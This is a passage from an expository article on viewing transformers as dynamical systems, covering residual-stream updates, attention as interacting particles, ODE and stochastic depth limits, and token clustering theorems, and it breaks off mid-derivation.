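# Transformers as Dynamical Systems: What the View Reveals About Model Behavior

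## The two ways in which a transformer is iterated

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. The state has to contain everything the rule needs to determine the next state, or its probabilities if chance plays a part.

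A transformer is iterated in two ways. Its layers update the same set of vectors one after another, and the text it produces is fed back in as input. Accounts of long-running chatbots and software agents now regularly use words such as "attractor", "drift" and "chaos", but the evidence for applying these words varies widely. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review of about 200 papers, labels each correspondence between dynamical systems and language models as proved for a model of the system, measured in trained networks, or only conjectured. To use these labels, readers need to know what a transformer computes and what the borrowed words mean.

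### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Before it starts, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still experiment on, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The Chinese open-weight models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) have about 128,000. Each token has an embedding, a learned vector of $d$ numbers. In the smallest GPT-2, $d$ is 768, and the model adds a second learned vector for the token's position to the embedding before the first layer (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026).

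After the embedding step, each position in the text carries one vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Each addition stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

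A layer makes two such additions. The attention block makes the first, and it is a weighted average over the tokens up to the present one. In the notation of Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, with the sum restricted to earlier positions as text generation requires, the update at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,V x_j, \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,\,Kx_j\rangle}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,\,Kx_k\rangle}}.$$

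Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the learned query, key and value matrices. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which serves as a similarity score. The weights $w_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The factor $\beta$, the attention sharpness, sets how strongly the average favors similar tokens. If two tokens have similarity scores of 1 and 0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at $\beta = 1$, but 0.993 and 0.007 at $\beta = 5$. Real layers run many of these averages, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

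The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, a small two-layer network (also called an MLP) that acts on each position separately. This means tokens influence one another only through attention, so most of the theory focuses on attention.

Normalization steps keep the numbers in range by rescaling each vector to a standard size, which places it close to a sphere. The original transformer does this after each block, while GPT and Llama models do it before. These models therefore rescale only the copy that enters the block, and the residual stream itself can keep growing.

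After the last layer the model normalizes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. The result is one score $z_y$, a logit, for every token $y$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}/T}}.$$

$T$ is the sampling temperature. If there are only two candidate tokens and their logits differ by 1, the more likely one has probability 0.73 at $T=1$, 0.88 at $T=0.5$ and 0.62 at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the sampler always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. The formula has the same form as the one for attention weights, so sampling temperature is easy to confuse with attention sharpness. Attention sharpness applies in every layer to tokens already in the text, whereas sampling temperature is applied once, after the last layer, to the candidates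 for the next token.

### Layers and text, side by side

In the two iterations below, $x^l$ is the residual stream at all positions before layer $l$, $f_l$ is everything that layer $l$ adds to it, and $s_n$ is a context of $n$ tokens.

| | Over layers | Over text |
|---|---|---|
| One step | $x^{l+1} = x^l + f_l(x^l)$ | sample $y_{n+1}$ from softmax$(z(s_n)/T)$, append it to get $s_{n+1}$, run again |
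| State | the residual stream at every position | the context: all the text the model reads |
| Time | depth time, the layer index | generation time, the count of tokens |
| Chance | none | enters with every sampled token, unless decoding is greedy |
| Rule | a different one in each layer | the same at every step |

The left column invites a reading of the layers as small steps along a differential equation, and the right column is a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. The weights stay frozen in both. (Training, which changes them, is a third iteration in Farid's scheme and a subject of its own.)

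Each step of generation time contains a complete run through depth time. A grid shows how the two fit together, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. The forward pass fills a new token's column from bottom to top, the sampler picks the next token from the distribution computed from the top vector, and that token starts the next column. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so adding a column doesn't change the vectors in earlier ones.

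Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call the path up a column a vertical trajectory and the path along a row, from one newest token to the next, a horizontal trajectory. Both are convenient to measure because each follows a single vector, but that vector is only part of the state. For depth, *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) defines the state as the representation of the entire sequence, because the next layer's attention will also read the other positions. Along the row, the next token's vector likewise depends on all the columns to its left. Such measurements therefore record a projection of the state, and two trajectories can meet in the projection while their states are far apart.

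The plain form $x + f(x)$ no longer covers every model either. The DeepSeek-V4 models carry four parallel streams per token, and their update is

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where $A_l$ mixes the four streams into one input for the layer $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the output, and $B_l$ mixes the streams among themselves. With unrestricted mixing, DeepSeek's engineers often saw training become numerically unstable once they stacked many layers. They therefore forced the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and its rows and columns to sum to one, which guarantees that the mixing never enlarges the state. This is still a discrete-time dynamical system, and the repair is a stability condition of the sort the theory deals in.

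### The vocabulary, on a single number

The remaining terms are easiest to learn where the state is one number. A standard example is the logistic map,

$$f(x) = r\,x\,(1-x),$$

a crude model of an animal population in which $x$ is its size as a fraction of the maximum and $r$ sets the rate of growth.

With $r = 2.5$ and a starting value of 0.5, applying the rule repeatedly gives the trajectory 0.5, 0.625, 0.586, 0.607, 0.597, ..., which converges to 0.6. This value is a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged: $2.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.6$.

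Whether a fixed point attracts nearby points depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the input changes the output. For one variable, it is the ordinary derivative, here $r(1-2x)$, which equals $-0.5$ at $x=0.6$. Each step roughly halves a small deviation and flips its sign, so 0.61 goes to about 0.595. The map has another fixed point at 0, where the derivative is 2.5 and small deviations grow. With many variables, a fixed point attracts nearby points if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has absolute value below one.

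The basin of attraction of 0.6, meaning the set of starting values whose trajectories end there, consists of all numbers strictly between 0 and 1. A trajectory that starts at 0.01 eventually approaches 0.6, whereas one that starts at 1.2 goes to $-0.6$, then to $-2.4$, and on toward minus infinity. *Definitions about attracting and repelling* (2001), a set of university course notes, calls a fixed point an attractor when its basin includes all points sufficiently close to it. So 0.6 is an attractor and 0 is not, although both are fixed points. People who apply the word to language models often skip this condition, but showing that a model reached some state does not show that nearby starts also lead there.

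An attractor can contain more than one state. At $r=3.3$ the fixed point has moved to about 0.697 and now repels, and almost every trajectory settles into alternating between 0.479 and 0.824. This is a limit cycle, a repeating sequence of states that nearby trajectories approach.

A metastable state looks like an attractor for a while. The map $x \mapsto x + x^2 + 0.0001$ has no fixed point, because every step adds at least 0.0001. Yet a trajectory that starts at $-0.1$ takes nearly 300 steps to reach 0.1, and then only eleven more to pass 1. An observer who watched for 200 steps would probably conclude that it had settled. Noise can produce the same appearance when random kicks eventually push a trajectory out of what would otherwise be an attractor.

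The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. At the fixed point for $r=2.5$ it is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so differences shrink. At $r=4$ the logistic map is chaotic and its exponent is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for almost every start. Differences double at each step on average, and two trajectories that begin one millionth apart have nothing to do with each other after about twenty steps, even though both stay between 0 and 1 for ever. Over a limited number of steps $K$ one can still compute a finite-time exponent, which in one dimension is

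$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\ln|f'(x_t)|.$$

With many variables, we replace the derivatives with the largest factor by which the product of the $K$ Jacobians can stretch a small change.

### Where the fit is loose

Two features of transformers get in the way of these definitions, one on each side of the table.

Iteration over depth has few steps. Farid puts the range at 6 to about 100 layers, and recent models are not obviously getting deeper. GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020, while the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 61 and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 40. With a full context of one million tokens, the depth state of the 61-layer model contains about 29 billion numbers, which are all updated together 61 times. Attractors and true Lyapunov exponents describe behavior as the number of steps goes to infinity, so a theorem of this kind is relevant to a real model only if convergence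 is fast enough to show within a few dozen steps.

Most of the notions have finite-time versions, but these are less well behaved. A finite-time Lyapunov exponent, for example, depends on the starting point and the number of steps. In the chaotic logistic map, starting at 0.3 gives an exponent of 0.74 over two steps and 0.09 over three, while the long-run value is 0.69.

Each layer also has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step. The logistic map with $r=2.5$ has a fixed point at 0.6, but the map with $r=3.2$ sends 0.6 to 0.768. A state would stay fixed throughout the network only if every layer added exactly zero to it.

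Generation, by contrast, can apply the same rule for a very long time, but its state is the whole context, which grows by one token per step, so it never returns exactly to an earlier state. When a model writes the same sentence over and over, only the recent text repeats, so Farid treats claims about loops and attractors in generation as claims about a projection of the state onto recent tokens. A deterministic system that returns to an earlier state must repeat itself forever. This doesn't apply to a model repeating a sentence, because its context after forty copies differs from its context after two, and it may therefore assign a different probability to stopping.

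One way around this is to assume a window of fixed length, as Jaca and colleagues do in their formal set-up. Each step drops the oldest vector and appends the newest, so the state keeps a constant size and can recur. A model that decodes greedily and reads only its latest million tokens has finitely many possible contexts, so it must eventually repeat itself. But with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible contexts has more than five million digits. The guarantee therefore has no practical value, and useful claims about loops have to come from what the model has learned.

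This vocabulary may still be useful for language models, but applying it requires stronger evidence. Calling the end of a conversation an attractor adds little unless it helps us predict which openings lead there, how long it takes to get there, or how large a disturbance would move the conversation away. Which of these concepts help us predict what a model does in a long interaction?

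## Layers as steps of a differential equation

A differential equation $dx/dt = f(x,t)$ assigns a velocity to every state at every moment. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve one on a computer, holds the velocity constant for a short time $h$, moves the state accordingly, and then computes a new velocity:

$$x(t+h) \approx x(t) + h\,f(x(t),t).$$

The residual update $x^{l+1} = x^l + f_l(x^l)$ has the same form as an Euler step, with depth time as $t$ and a step size of $h=1$. We can also write each layer's addition as $1/L$ times some function, where $L$ is the number of layers. The step size is then $h=1/L$, so the whole network covers one unit of depth time, and a deeper network takes smaller steps.

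The equation $dx/dt=-x$ with $x(0)=1$ has the exact solution $e^{-1}\approx 0.368$ at $t=1$. With $L$ Euler steps, each step multiplies $x$ by $1-1/L$, which gives 0.316 after 4 steps, 0.352 after 12 and 0.366 after 100. The error is roughly $0.18/L$, so doubling the depth roughly halves it.

If the step stays at 1 and the rate rises to 2.5, the solution of $dx/dt=-2.5x$ decays even faster and is below 0.0001 by $t=4$. Euler's method computes $x-2.5x=-1.5x$ at each step, which gives 1, $-1.5$, 2.25, $-3.375$, 5.06. The velocity is correct at the start of each step, but Euler's method holds it constant for too long, so the state overshoots zero. Steps shorter than 0.8 would stop the growth, and steps shorter than 0.4 would also stop the sign changes. Zero is an attractor of the differential equation but a repelling fixed point of the layers meant to approximate it. Results about the equation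 therefore apply to a network only if its steps are small enough.

### From residual networks to interacting particles

Residual networks, or ResNets, are image classifiers that used the additive update before transformers existed. Farid traces the reading of their layers as Euler steps to Weinan E (2017) and to Haber and Ruthotto (2017), who also used the stability theory of differential equations to design networks. Chen and colleagues (2018) then replaced the separate layers with a "neural ODE" (ordinary differential equation), in which a network outputs the velocity and a numerical solver computes the output $x(1)$ from the input $x(0)$.

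One attraction of neural ODEs was that they could be trained with less memory. Training normally stores the state after every layer, but a solver can recover those states by running backward from $x(1)$. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) reports that computing the gradients of a 152-layer ResNet takes about 22 GiB of memory for a batch of 128 images, while the weights take 220 MiB. Neural ODEs did well in physical modeling and in generating data, but they did not replace ResNets in image classification. The best neural ODE that Sander and colleagues knew of only matched an 18-layer ResNet on the large ImageNet dataset.

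Text requires an extension, because its length varies and a transformer layer contains two different blocks. Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, treat the tokens as $n$ particles that obey

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F(x_i, [x_1,\dots,x_n], t) + G(x_i,t).$$

Here $F$ is the force that the particles exert on one another, which corresponds to attention, and $G$ moves each particle independently of the others, as the feed-forward block does. Lu and colleagues call $F$ the diffusion term and $G$ the convection term, although $F$ contains no randomness. The equation applies both terms at once, whereas a transformer layer applies $F$ first and then $G$ to the result, which is known as Lie–Trotter splitting.

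Splitting introduces its own error because the order of the two moves matters. Suppose $F=-x$ pulls a particle toward zero while $G=1$ pushes it to the right, and the particle starts at 0. After a time of 0.5, the exact position is 0.393. Applying $F$ first leaves the particle at 0, and $G$ then moves it to 0.5. The Strang–Marchuk scheme instead applies half of $G$, all of $F$ and the other half of $G$. The particle moves to 0.25, shrinks back to 0.152 and ends at 0.402, much closer to the exact position. In general, the error of one step of size $\gamma$ is of order $\gamma^2$ for the first scheme and $\gamma^3$ for the second.

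Lu and colleagues built this scheme into a transformer. Their "Macaron" layer puts attention between two feed-forward blocks, each with half weight. They halved the inner width of the feed-forward blocks to keep the number of parameters the same. On English-to-German translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 27.3 to 28.9 for the base model and from 28.4 to 30.2 for the large one. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, a Macaron model averaged 79.7, compared with 77.4 for an ordinary 12-layer model trained on the same data.

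These gains are weak evidence for the differential equation. The error orders $\gamma^2$ and $\gamma^3$ hold when a solver follows $F$ and $G$ exactly within each sub-step. A transformer block instead takes a single Euler step, which generally has an error of order $\gamma^2$, so the advantage of $\gamma^3$ is lost. The layers also have no given equation to approximate, because training fits the weights to whichever layout is used. The improvement may come from having more feed-forward blocks, since Lu and colleagues observe that stacking more of them helps at a fixed number of parameters.

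The correspondence holds by definition, because Lu and colleagues define $\gamma F$ as whatever the attention block computes, which works for any weights and any $\gamma$. One can always draw a smooth curve of velocities through finitely many layers and call the network an Euler scheme for it. The correspondence is informative only if the network's states stay close to the exact solution of the differential equation.

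### Conditions for a continuous limit

Sander and colleagues studied how close they stay in ResNets of the form

$$x^{l+1}=x^l+\tfrac{1}{L}f(x^l,\theta_l),$$

where $\theta_l$ stands for the weights of layer $l$. They connect the layers by a smooth velocity field and compare the network with the solution $x(t)$ of the resulting equation. The distance satisfies

$$\left\|x^l-x(l/L)\right\|\;\le\;\frac{e^{\Lambda}-1}{2\Lambda}\cdot\frac{C_L}{L}.$$

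The Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ limits how much the velocities of two states can differ, relative to the distance between the states. $C_L$ is the largest acceleration along the flow. For $dx/dt=-x$, both constants equal 1 and the bound is $0.86/L$. At 12 layers, the bound is 0.072 and the actual error is 0.016.

The factor $1/L$ looks reassuring, but $C_L$ can cancel it. Acceleration includes the change in the weights with depth. If the updates of neighboring layers differ by a fixed amount, the velocity has to change by that amount within a depth time of $1/L$, and $C_L$ grows in proportion to $L$. In one of their examples the weights alternate between $1$ and $-1$ and each layer adds $\theta_l^2/L$. Starting from 0, the network always outputs 1. A differential equation that interpolates the weights passes through $\theta=0$ between every two layers, and its output is $1/3$ at any depth.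 (Interpolating the updates instead of the weights would remove the gap here, since every update is the same. A network has many associated differential equations, and some fit better than others.)

Sometimes no interpolation works. In one dimension, two solutions of the same differential equation can never cross, because they would have the same velocity from the point where they met. Sander and colleagues trained 300-layer ResNets on the functions $x^2/2$ and $-x^2/2$. The second function reverses the order of positive inputs, and the trajectories of the network trained on it cross.

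Continuous depth therefore requires small updates and weights that vary smoothly from layer to layer. There is some reason to expect that training preserves this smoothness, since neighboring layers receive similar gradients if their states are similar. Sander and colleagues proved that it does for linear layers, provided that the initial loss is small and neighboring weights start within a distance of order $1/L$. The network then stays within order $1/L$ of a differential equation throughout training.

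Their experiments with ordinary image networks were less encouraging. Adding the factor $1/L$ to a 101-layer ResNet did not hurt its ImageNet accuracy (77.9%, against 77.8% without it). But training failed when they recovered the states of a 23-block stretch of that network by stepping backward, because backward steps don't exactly undo forward ones. In the test equation with $L=4$, a forward step multiplies by 0.75 and a backward step by 1.25, so four steps forward and four back turn 1 into 0.77 instead of returning it to 1. With $L=100$, 100 steps each way give 0.99. Backward stepping did work on ImageNet when they started from a network with shared weights, extended it to 100 blocks per stage and then let the weights differ, which raised accuracy from 73.1% to 75.1%.

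Attention brings a further difficulty. It has no single Lipschitz constant, because longer token vectors make the attention weights react more sharply, and without one the equation might not even have a solution for all times. Castin, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers*, settle this for models made of attention alone. They describe the tokens by a distribution $\mu$ that moves with the attention velocity $\Gamma_\mu$:

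$$\partial_t\mu+\operatorname{div}(\mu\,\Gamma_\mu)=0.$$

The equation has exactly one solution if the initial tokens lie in a bounded region, as those of any finite text do. Similar inputs then stay similar over any fixed depth time. The theorem also covers multiple attention heads and the causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later ones.

If inputs are unbounded, the differential equation may not have a solution at every depth. For example, if tokens are normally distributed around zero, the query and key matrices are the identity, and the value matrix is $\varepsilon$ times the identity, then the variance $v$ along each main axis obeys $dv/dt=2\varepsilon v^2$. Starting from 1 with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the variance reaches infinity at $t=5$. A stack of layers with these weights would still produce finite numbers at that depth, but there would be no solution for them to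 approximate.

### Limits with random weights

Engineers initialize every weight independently, so neighboring layers don't start with similar weights, and a plot of one weight against depth is noise however many layers there are. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (Gibson and Reisinger, 2026) points out that such a sequence has no meaningful continuous counterpart. Proofs of a limit therefore replace the individual weights with their distribution at each depth, and the velocity becomes an average over that distribution.

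For a long time this seemed to require very wide layers, so that each layer would contain enough units to average over. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proved that depth is enough. When each layer moves the state only slightly, the state is almost the same across many neighboring layers and responds to the average of their weights. With $M$ units per layer, a fixed embedding dimension and a fixed number of training steps, the error is of order

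$$\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{LM}},$$

and it vanishes with growing depth even if $M=1$. The first term is the Euler error, and the second comes from sampling $LM$ random units.

The sampling error matters more in practice. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, let the embedding dimension $D$ grow as well, for ResNets with feed-forward blocks and no attention. The sampling error is then of order $\sqrt{D/(LM)}$. Designers usually make $M$ proportional to $D$, in which case this term shrinks only like $1/\sqrt L$, and halving it takes four times as many layers. (A third term depends on how well the embedding represents the data.)

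Gibson and Reisinger proved a similar limit for attention and for AdamW, the optimizer used to train most large language models. With $L$ layers and $H$ heads, the error is of order $L^{-1}+L^{-1/3}H^{-1/2}$, regardless of the number of tokens. AdamW makes the proof easier because its weight decay keeps the weights in a bounded region.

All these results scale the updates by $1/L$. At this scale, independent random updates largely cancel. In a network with 100 layers, updates of size 0.01 in random directions add up to a displacement of only about 0.1. A very deep network with fresh random weights therefore barely changes its input, and training has to produce updates that point the same way. At $1/\sqrt L$, the hundred updates have size 0.1 and add up to about 1. The randomness then remains in the limit, which is a stochastic differential equation, one with random noise at every instant.

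Neither scaling is simply correct. Chizat shows that $1/\sqrt L$ leads to a "lazy" regime in which each block responds only linearly to changes in its weights. He cites experiments by Dey and colleagues (2025) that suggest this hurts performance. In those experiments, transformers scaled by $1/L$ did well at large-scale language modeling.

*Homogenized Transformers* (Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet, 2026) classifies the limits of attention with independent random weights and step size $\eta$. After $L$ layers, the average effect of the heads adds up to about $\eta L$ and the fluctuations to about $\sqrt{\alpha\eta L}$. Here $\alpha=\eta\sigma^2/H$, where $H$ is the number of heads and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of one head's update. If $\alpha\eta L$ goes to zero, the limit is an ordinary differential equation. If it stays of order one, the limit is stochastic, and if it grows, noise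 dominates. The basic deterministic limit also requires $\eta^2L$ to vanish, and the stochastic limit requires $\eta^3L$ to vanish. With standard initialization the heads average to zero, so the tokens move only in the stochastic limit.

Normalization adds an inward drift to the stochastic equation. A perpendicular step of size $\epsilon$ lengthens a unit vector to $\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}\approx 1+\epsilon^2/2$, and normalization shortens it back to length 1. Over $L$ steps of size $1/L$, these corrections add up to $1/(2L)$, which vanishes as $L$ grows, but with steps of size $1/\sqrt L$ they add up to $1/2$ at any depth. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) derives this drift for random value matrices and shows that the tokens would leave the sphere without it.

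In *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models*, Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues (2026) include the feed-forward blocks. They keep the attention weights fixed and scale attention by $T/L$, where $T$ is the total depth time. They draw new feed-forward weights in each layer and scale those blocks by $\sqrt{T/L}$. In the limit, attention becomes a steady drift and the feed-forward blocks become noise. All tokens pass through the same random block at a given depth, so tokens at nearly the same position receive nearly the same random update, which can itself synchronize them. The mean squared distance between the network and its limit is of order $\log L/L+1/m$, where $m$ is the width of the feed-forward blocks.

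The models behind these limits keep different parts of a transformer:

| | Blocks | Weights | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues | general residual blocks; linear ones for the result on training | smooth across layers | ordinary |
| Chizat | general residual blocks | random, then trained | ordinary |
| Gibson and Reisinger | attention without normalization | random, then trained | ordinary |
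| Koubbi and colleagues | attention with normalization | random, untrained | ordinary or stochastic |
| Fedorov and colleagues | attention with normalization | random value matrices, fixed queries and keys | stochastic |
| Agazzi and colleagues | attention, feed-forward and normalization | fixed attention, random feed-forward | stochastic |

The four transformer models in the table let every token attend to all the others, which fits image models better than text generators. The model with the most complete layer is also untrained, so no result here covers a trained language model with all its parts.

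### What the continuous model offers and what it omits

The main practical benefit of this view so far is that it makes step size a design choice. Farid points out that several methods for stabilizing transformers amount to choosing a step size, including making residual branches smaller at initialization and normalizing inside the branch. In ResNets that share weights across blocks, Sander and colleagues found that the usual update worked poorly at large depth, while the version scaled by $1/L$ kept working.

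Differential equations also yield stability conditions on the weights. Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, study attention with the same matrices at every depth. If $W$, the scaled product of the query and key matrices, is positive definite and $A=W(V^\top)^{-1}$ is negative definite, where $V$ is the value matrix, every token converges to zero. Roughly, each token attends to tokens that point in its own direction and then moves in the opposite direction. In their simulations, nearly all other combinations sent tokens to infinity. They found that convergence to zero hurts a model's performance and that rotary positional encoding, a common way to give the model each token's position, counteracts this convergence. They modified their models based on these findings.

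These conditions have the same weakness as the Euler reading, because a discrete network can diverge when the differential equation converges. For a single token, attention reduces to multiplication by the value matrix. In one dimension with $W=1$ and $V=-2.5$, the condition for convergence holds, and solutions of the equation $dx/dt=-2.5x$ decay to zero. Layers with unit steps instead multiply the token by $-1.5$, so its magnitude grows with each layer. The condition restricts only signs, but whether a discrete network converges also depends on magnitudes.

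Error bounds give little help in deciding whether a real model is close to a differential equation. The bound of Koubbi and colleagues contains a factor $e^{C\eta L}$ with $C\ge1$. With step size $\eta=1/L$, this factor is constant. With unit steps and the 61 layers of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, it exceeds $10^{26}$, which makes the bound too loose to rule out any behavior. The model may still be close to a differential equation, but evidence for that would have to come from measuring the model.

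Such measurements can test whether a network is near the deterministic limit, where a single layer contributes only about $1/L$ of the total change. Removing one layer should then barely matter, and neighboring layers should do similar things. A network in which one layer performs a step that no other layer can replace is not in this regime, even if the network's average update is small.

Most theory of attention simplifies further by using the same weights at every layer. Koubbi and colleagues offer the justification that the average over many independent layers acts like one layer applied repeatedly. Strictly, this holds only before training, because training makes the weights of different layers depend on one another. Using the same weights restores a fixed rule, so the system can have fixed points and attractors in the proper sense. Mathematicians also used this simplification when they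 first proved that attention gathers tokens into clusters.

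## Why attention pulls tokens together

When every layer uses the same weights, attention becomes a system of interacting particles, which mathematicians can study with standard tools. In *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) proved that the tokens in a simple version of this system converge to a single point under a wide range of conditions. This version leaves out much of a real transformer, so applying each theorem to real models requires checking its conditions.

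### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Each of the $n$ tokens is a vector $x_i$ of length 1, which places it on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The sphere stands in for normalization. For each token, the model computes the same attention average as before, but over all $n$ tokens,

$$a_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,Vx_j,\qquad w_{ij}\propto e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,\,Kx_j\rangle},$$

and the token then moves according to

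$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_i-\langle x_i,a_i\rangle\,x_i.$$

The subtracted term is the part of $a_i$ that points along $x_i$. What remains is tangent to the sphere, so the token changes direction but keeps its length.

Geshkovski and colleagues keep $Q$, $K$ and $V$ constant over depth. They use a single attention head, let every token attend to all the others without a causal mask, and omit the feed-forward blocks. Only the tokens' starting positions carry information about word order. They also drop the learned scale factors that follow normalization. In ALBERT, a language model that reuses its weights in every layer, these factors have a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so dropping them changes little there. Omitting the feed-forward blocks matters more, and Geshkovski and colleagues do not think their methods can handle the full layer.

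Most of the theorems set $Q$, $K$ and $V$ to the identity matrix $I$. The similarity of two tokens is then the cosine of the angle between them, and each token moves toward its neighbors. If $V=-I$, tokens repel one another. Softmax sets how much each neighbor affects a token, and $V$ sets the direction of that effect, so softmax alone does not create the attraction.

Rigollet points out that with identity matrices the equation is the same as "blurring mean shift", an older method for finding clusters in data. Each token climbs the function

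$$\log \sum_j e^{-\beta\|x-x_j\|^2/2},$$

which is high where tokens are dense. Since the tokens themselves make up the hills, every step uphill makes the hills higher and steeper.

### Two tokens, and the Kuramoto model

Suppose there are two tokens on a circle, at an angle $\varphi$ from each other, and all matrices are the identity. Each token gives the other a weight of $1/(1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\varphi)})$ and keeps the rest for itself. Its pull toward itself has no tangential part, and the pull toward the other has a tangential part of $\sin\varphi$. Both tokens move, so

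$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=-\frac{2\sin\varphi}{1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\varphi)}}.$$

At 90 degrees and $\beta=1$, the angle shrinks at 0.54 radians per unit of depth time. At $\beta=5$ the speed is only 0.013, because each token gives more than 99% of its attention to itself. Shrinking the angle from 90 to 10 degrees takes 2.9 units of time at $\beta=1$ and 18 units at $\beta=5$. Once the tokens are close, the denominator approaches 2 and the angle decays like $e^{-t}$, so $\beta$ hardly matters.

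The pulls vanish at two fixed points, an attracting one at $\varphi=0$ and a repelling one at $\varphi=180^\circ$. Small deviations from the repelling point grow at the rate $2/(1+e^{2\beta})$, which is 0.24 at $\beta=1$ and 0.00009 at $\beta=5$. Two tokens that start almost opposite each other will still meet, but when $\beta$ is large they need far more depth than any network has.

For $n$ tokens with angles $\theta_i$, replacing the softmax denominator by $n$ gives the simpler equation

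$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\beta\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j).$$

At $\beta=0$ this is a special case of the model that Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced in 1975 to explain how coupled oscillators fall into step. In Kuramoto's general model each oscillator also has its own natural frequency. Weak coupling then fails to synchronize the oscillators, coupling above a threshold synchronizes some of them, and very strong coupling synchronizes all. Tokens with identity matrices correspond to oscillators with equal frequencies, which have no threshold to overcome. Each one moves toward the average direction $\psi$ of the group,

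$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=-r\sin(\theta_i-\psi),$$

where $r$ is the length of the average vector. As the tokens gather, $r$ grows and the pull gets stronger.

Sharper attention shortens the range of the force. At $\beta=5$, two tokens 10 degrees apart attract each other 24 times as strongly as two that are 90 degrees apart, and about 3,600 times as strongly as two that are 150 degrees apart. Nearby tokens therefore merge first, which can leave several separate clusters for a long time.

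### An energy that only rises

The sphere model has a quantity that never decreases along a trajectory, the interaction energy

$$E=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}}{2\beta}.$$

For two tokens at $\beta=1$, the interaction energy is 0.77 when they are opposite, 0.93 when they are at right angles and 1.36 when they coincide. It is largest exactly when all tokens share one point.

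If $n$ replaces the softmax denominator $Z_i$, the tokens follow the steepest path uphill on $E$, so the system is a gradient flow. Dividing by $Z_i$ instead changes each token's speed by a different factor but not its direction, so the energy still rises. Geshkovski and colleagues show that the softmax system also follows steepest ascent if the movements of each token $i$ are measured with a weight of $Z_i$. The argument also works when $V=Q^\top K$ and this matrix is symmetric.

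A rising energy rules out limit cycles because a trajectory cannot return to a state with less energy. With other matrices, tokens can cycle forever. For example, if $V$ rotates every vector on the circle by 90 degrees, tokens that coincide have an average perpendicular to their position, so the cluster moves around the circle at constant speed. Training does not force value matrices to be symmetric or to match $Q^\top K$.

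### Convergence to one cluster

The central theorem is that, in the sphere model with identity matrices, all tokens converge to the same point from almost every starting position. This holds for any number of tokens, any $\beta\ge0$ and any dimension $d\ge3$. The exceptions, such as two exactly opposite tokens, have zero volume. Markdahl and colleagues had proved a more general result in 2018, in work on how groups of agents reach agreement. Criscitiello, Rebjock and colleagues (2024) explain in *Synchronization on circles and spheres with nonlinear interactions* that it holds for any attraction that derives from an increasing, convex function of similarity. Tokens need not all interact, as long as the links connect them all and each link acts equally in both directions, a condition that a causal mask violates.

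The set of one-cluster states is an attractor, and its basin contains almost every starting state. A single one-cluster state is a fixed point but not an attractor, because if all the tokens shift slightly together, they stay at the new point instead of returning. The cluster's location therefore still depends on the input, but the tokens at different positions have become identical. A language model in this state would give the same next-token probabilities after every word of its text, so no working model has fully reached it by its last layer.

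The proof uses two classical theorems and one calculation. Łojasiewicz's theorem guarantees that steepest ascent converges to a fixed point if the energy is smooth enough (real-analytic). The center-stable manifold theorem implies that almost no trajectory converges to a fixed point where some small move increases the energy at second order. The calculation must then show that every fixed point has such a move unless all its tokens coincide.

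To find one, pick a random vector $w$ with independent standard normal entries and nudge every token toward it, adding $\varepsilon(w-\langle w,x_i\rangle x_i)$ and restoring unit length. Averaged over $w$, the similarity $t$ of a pair changes by about

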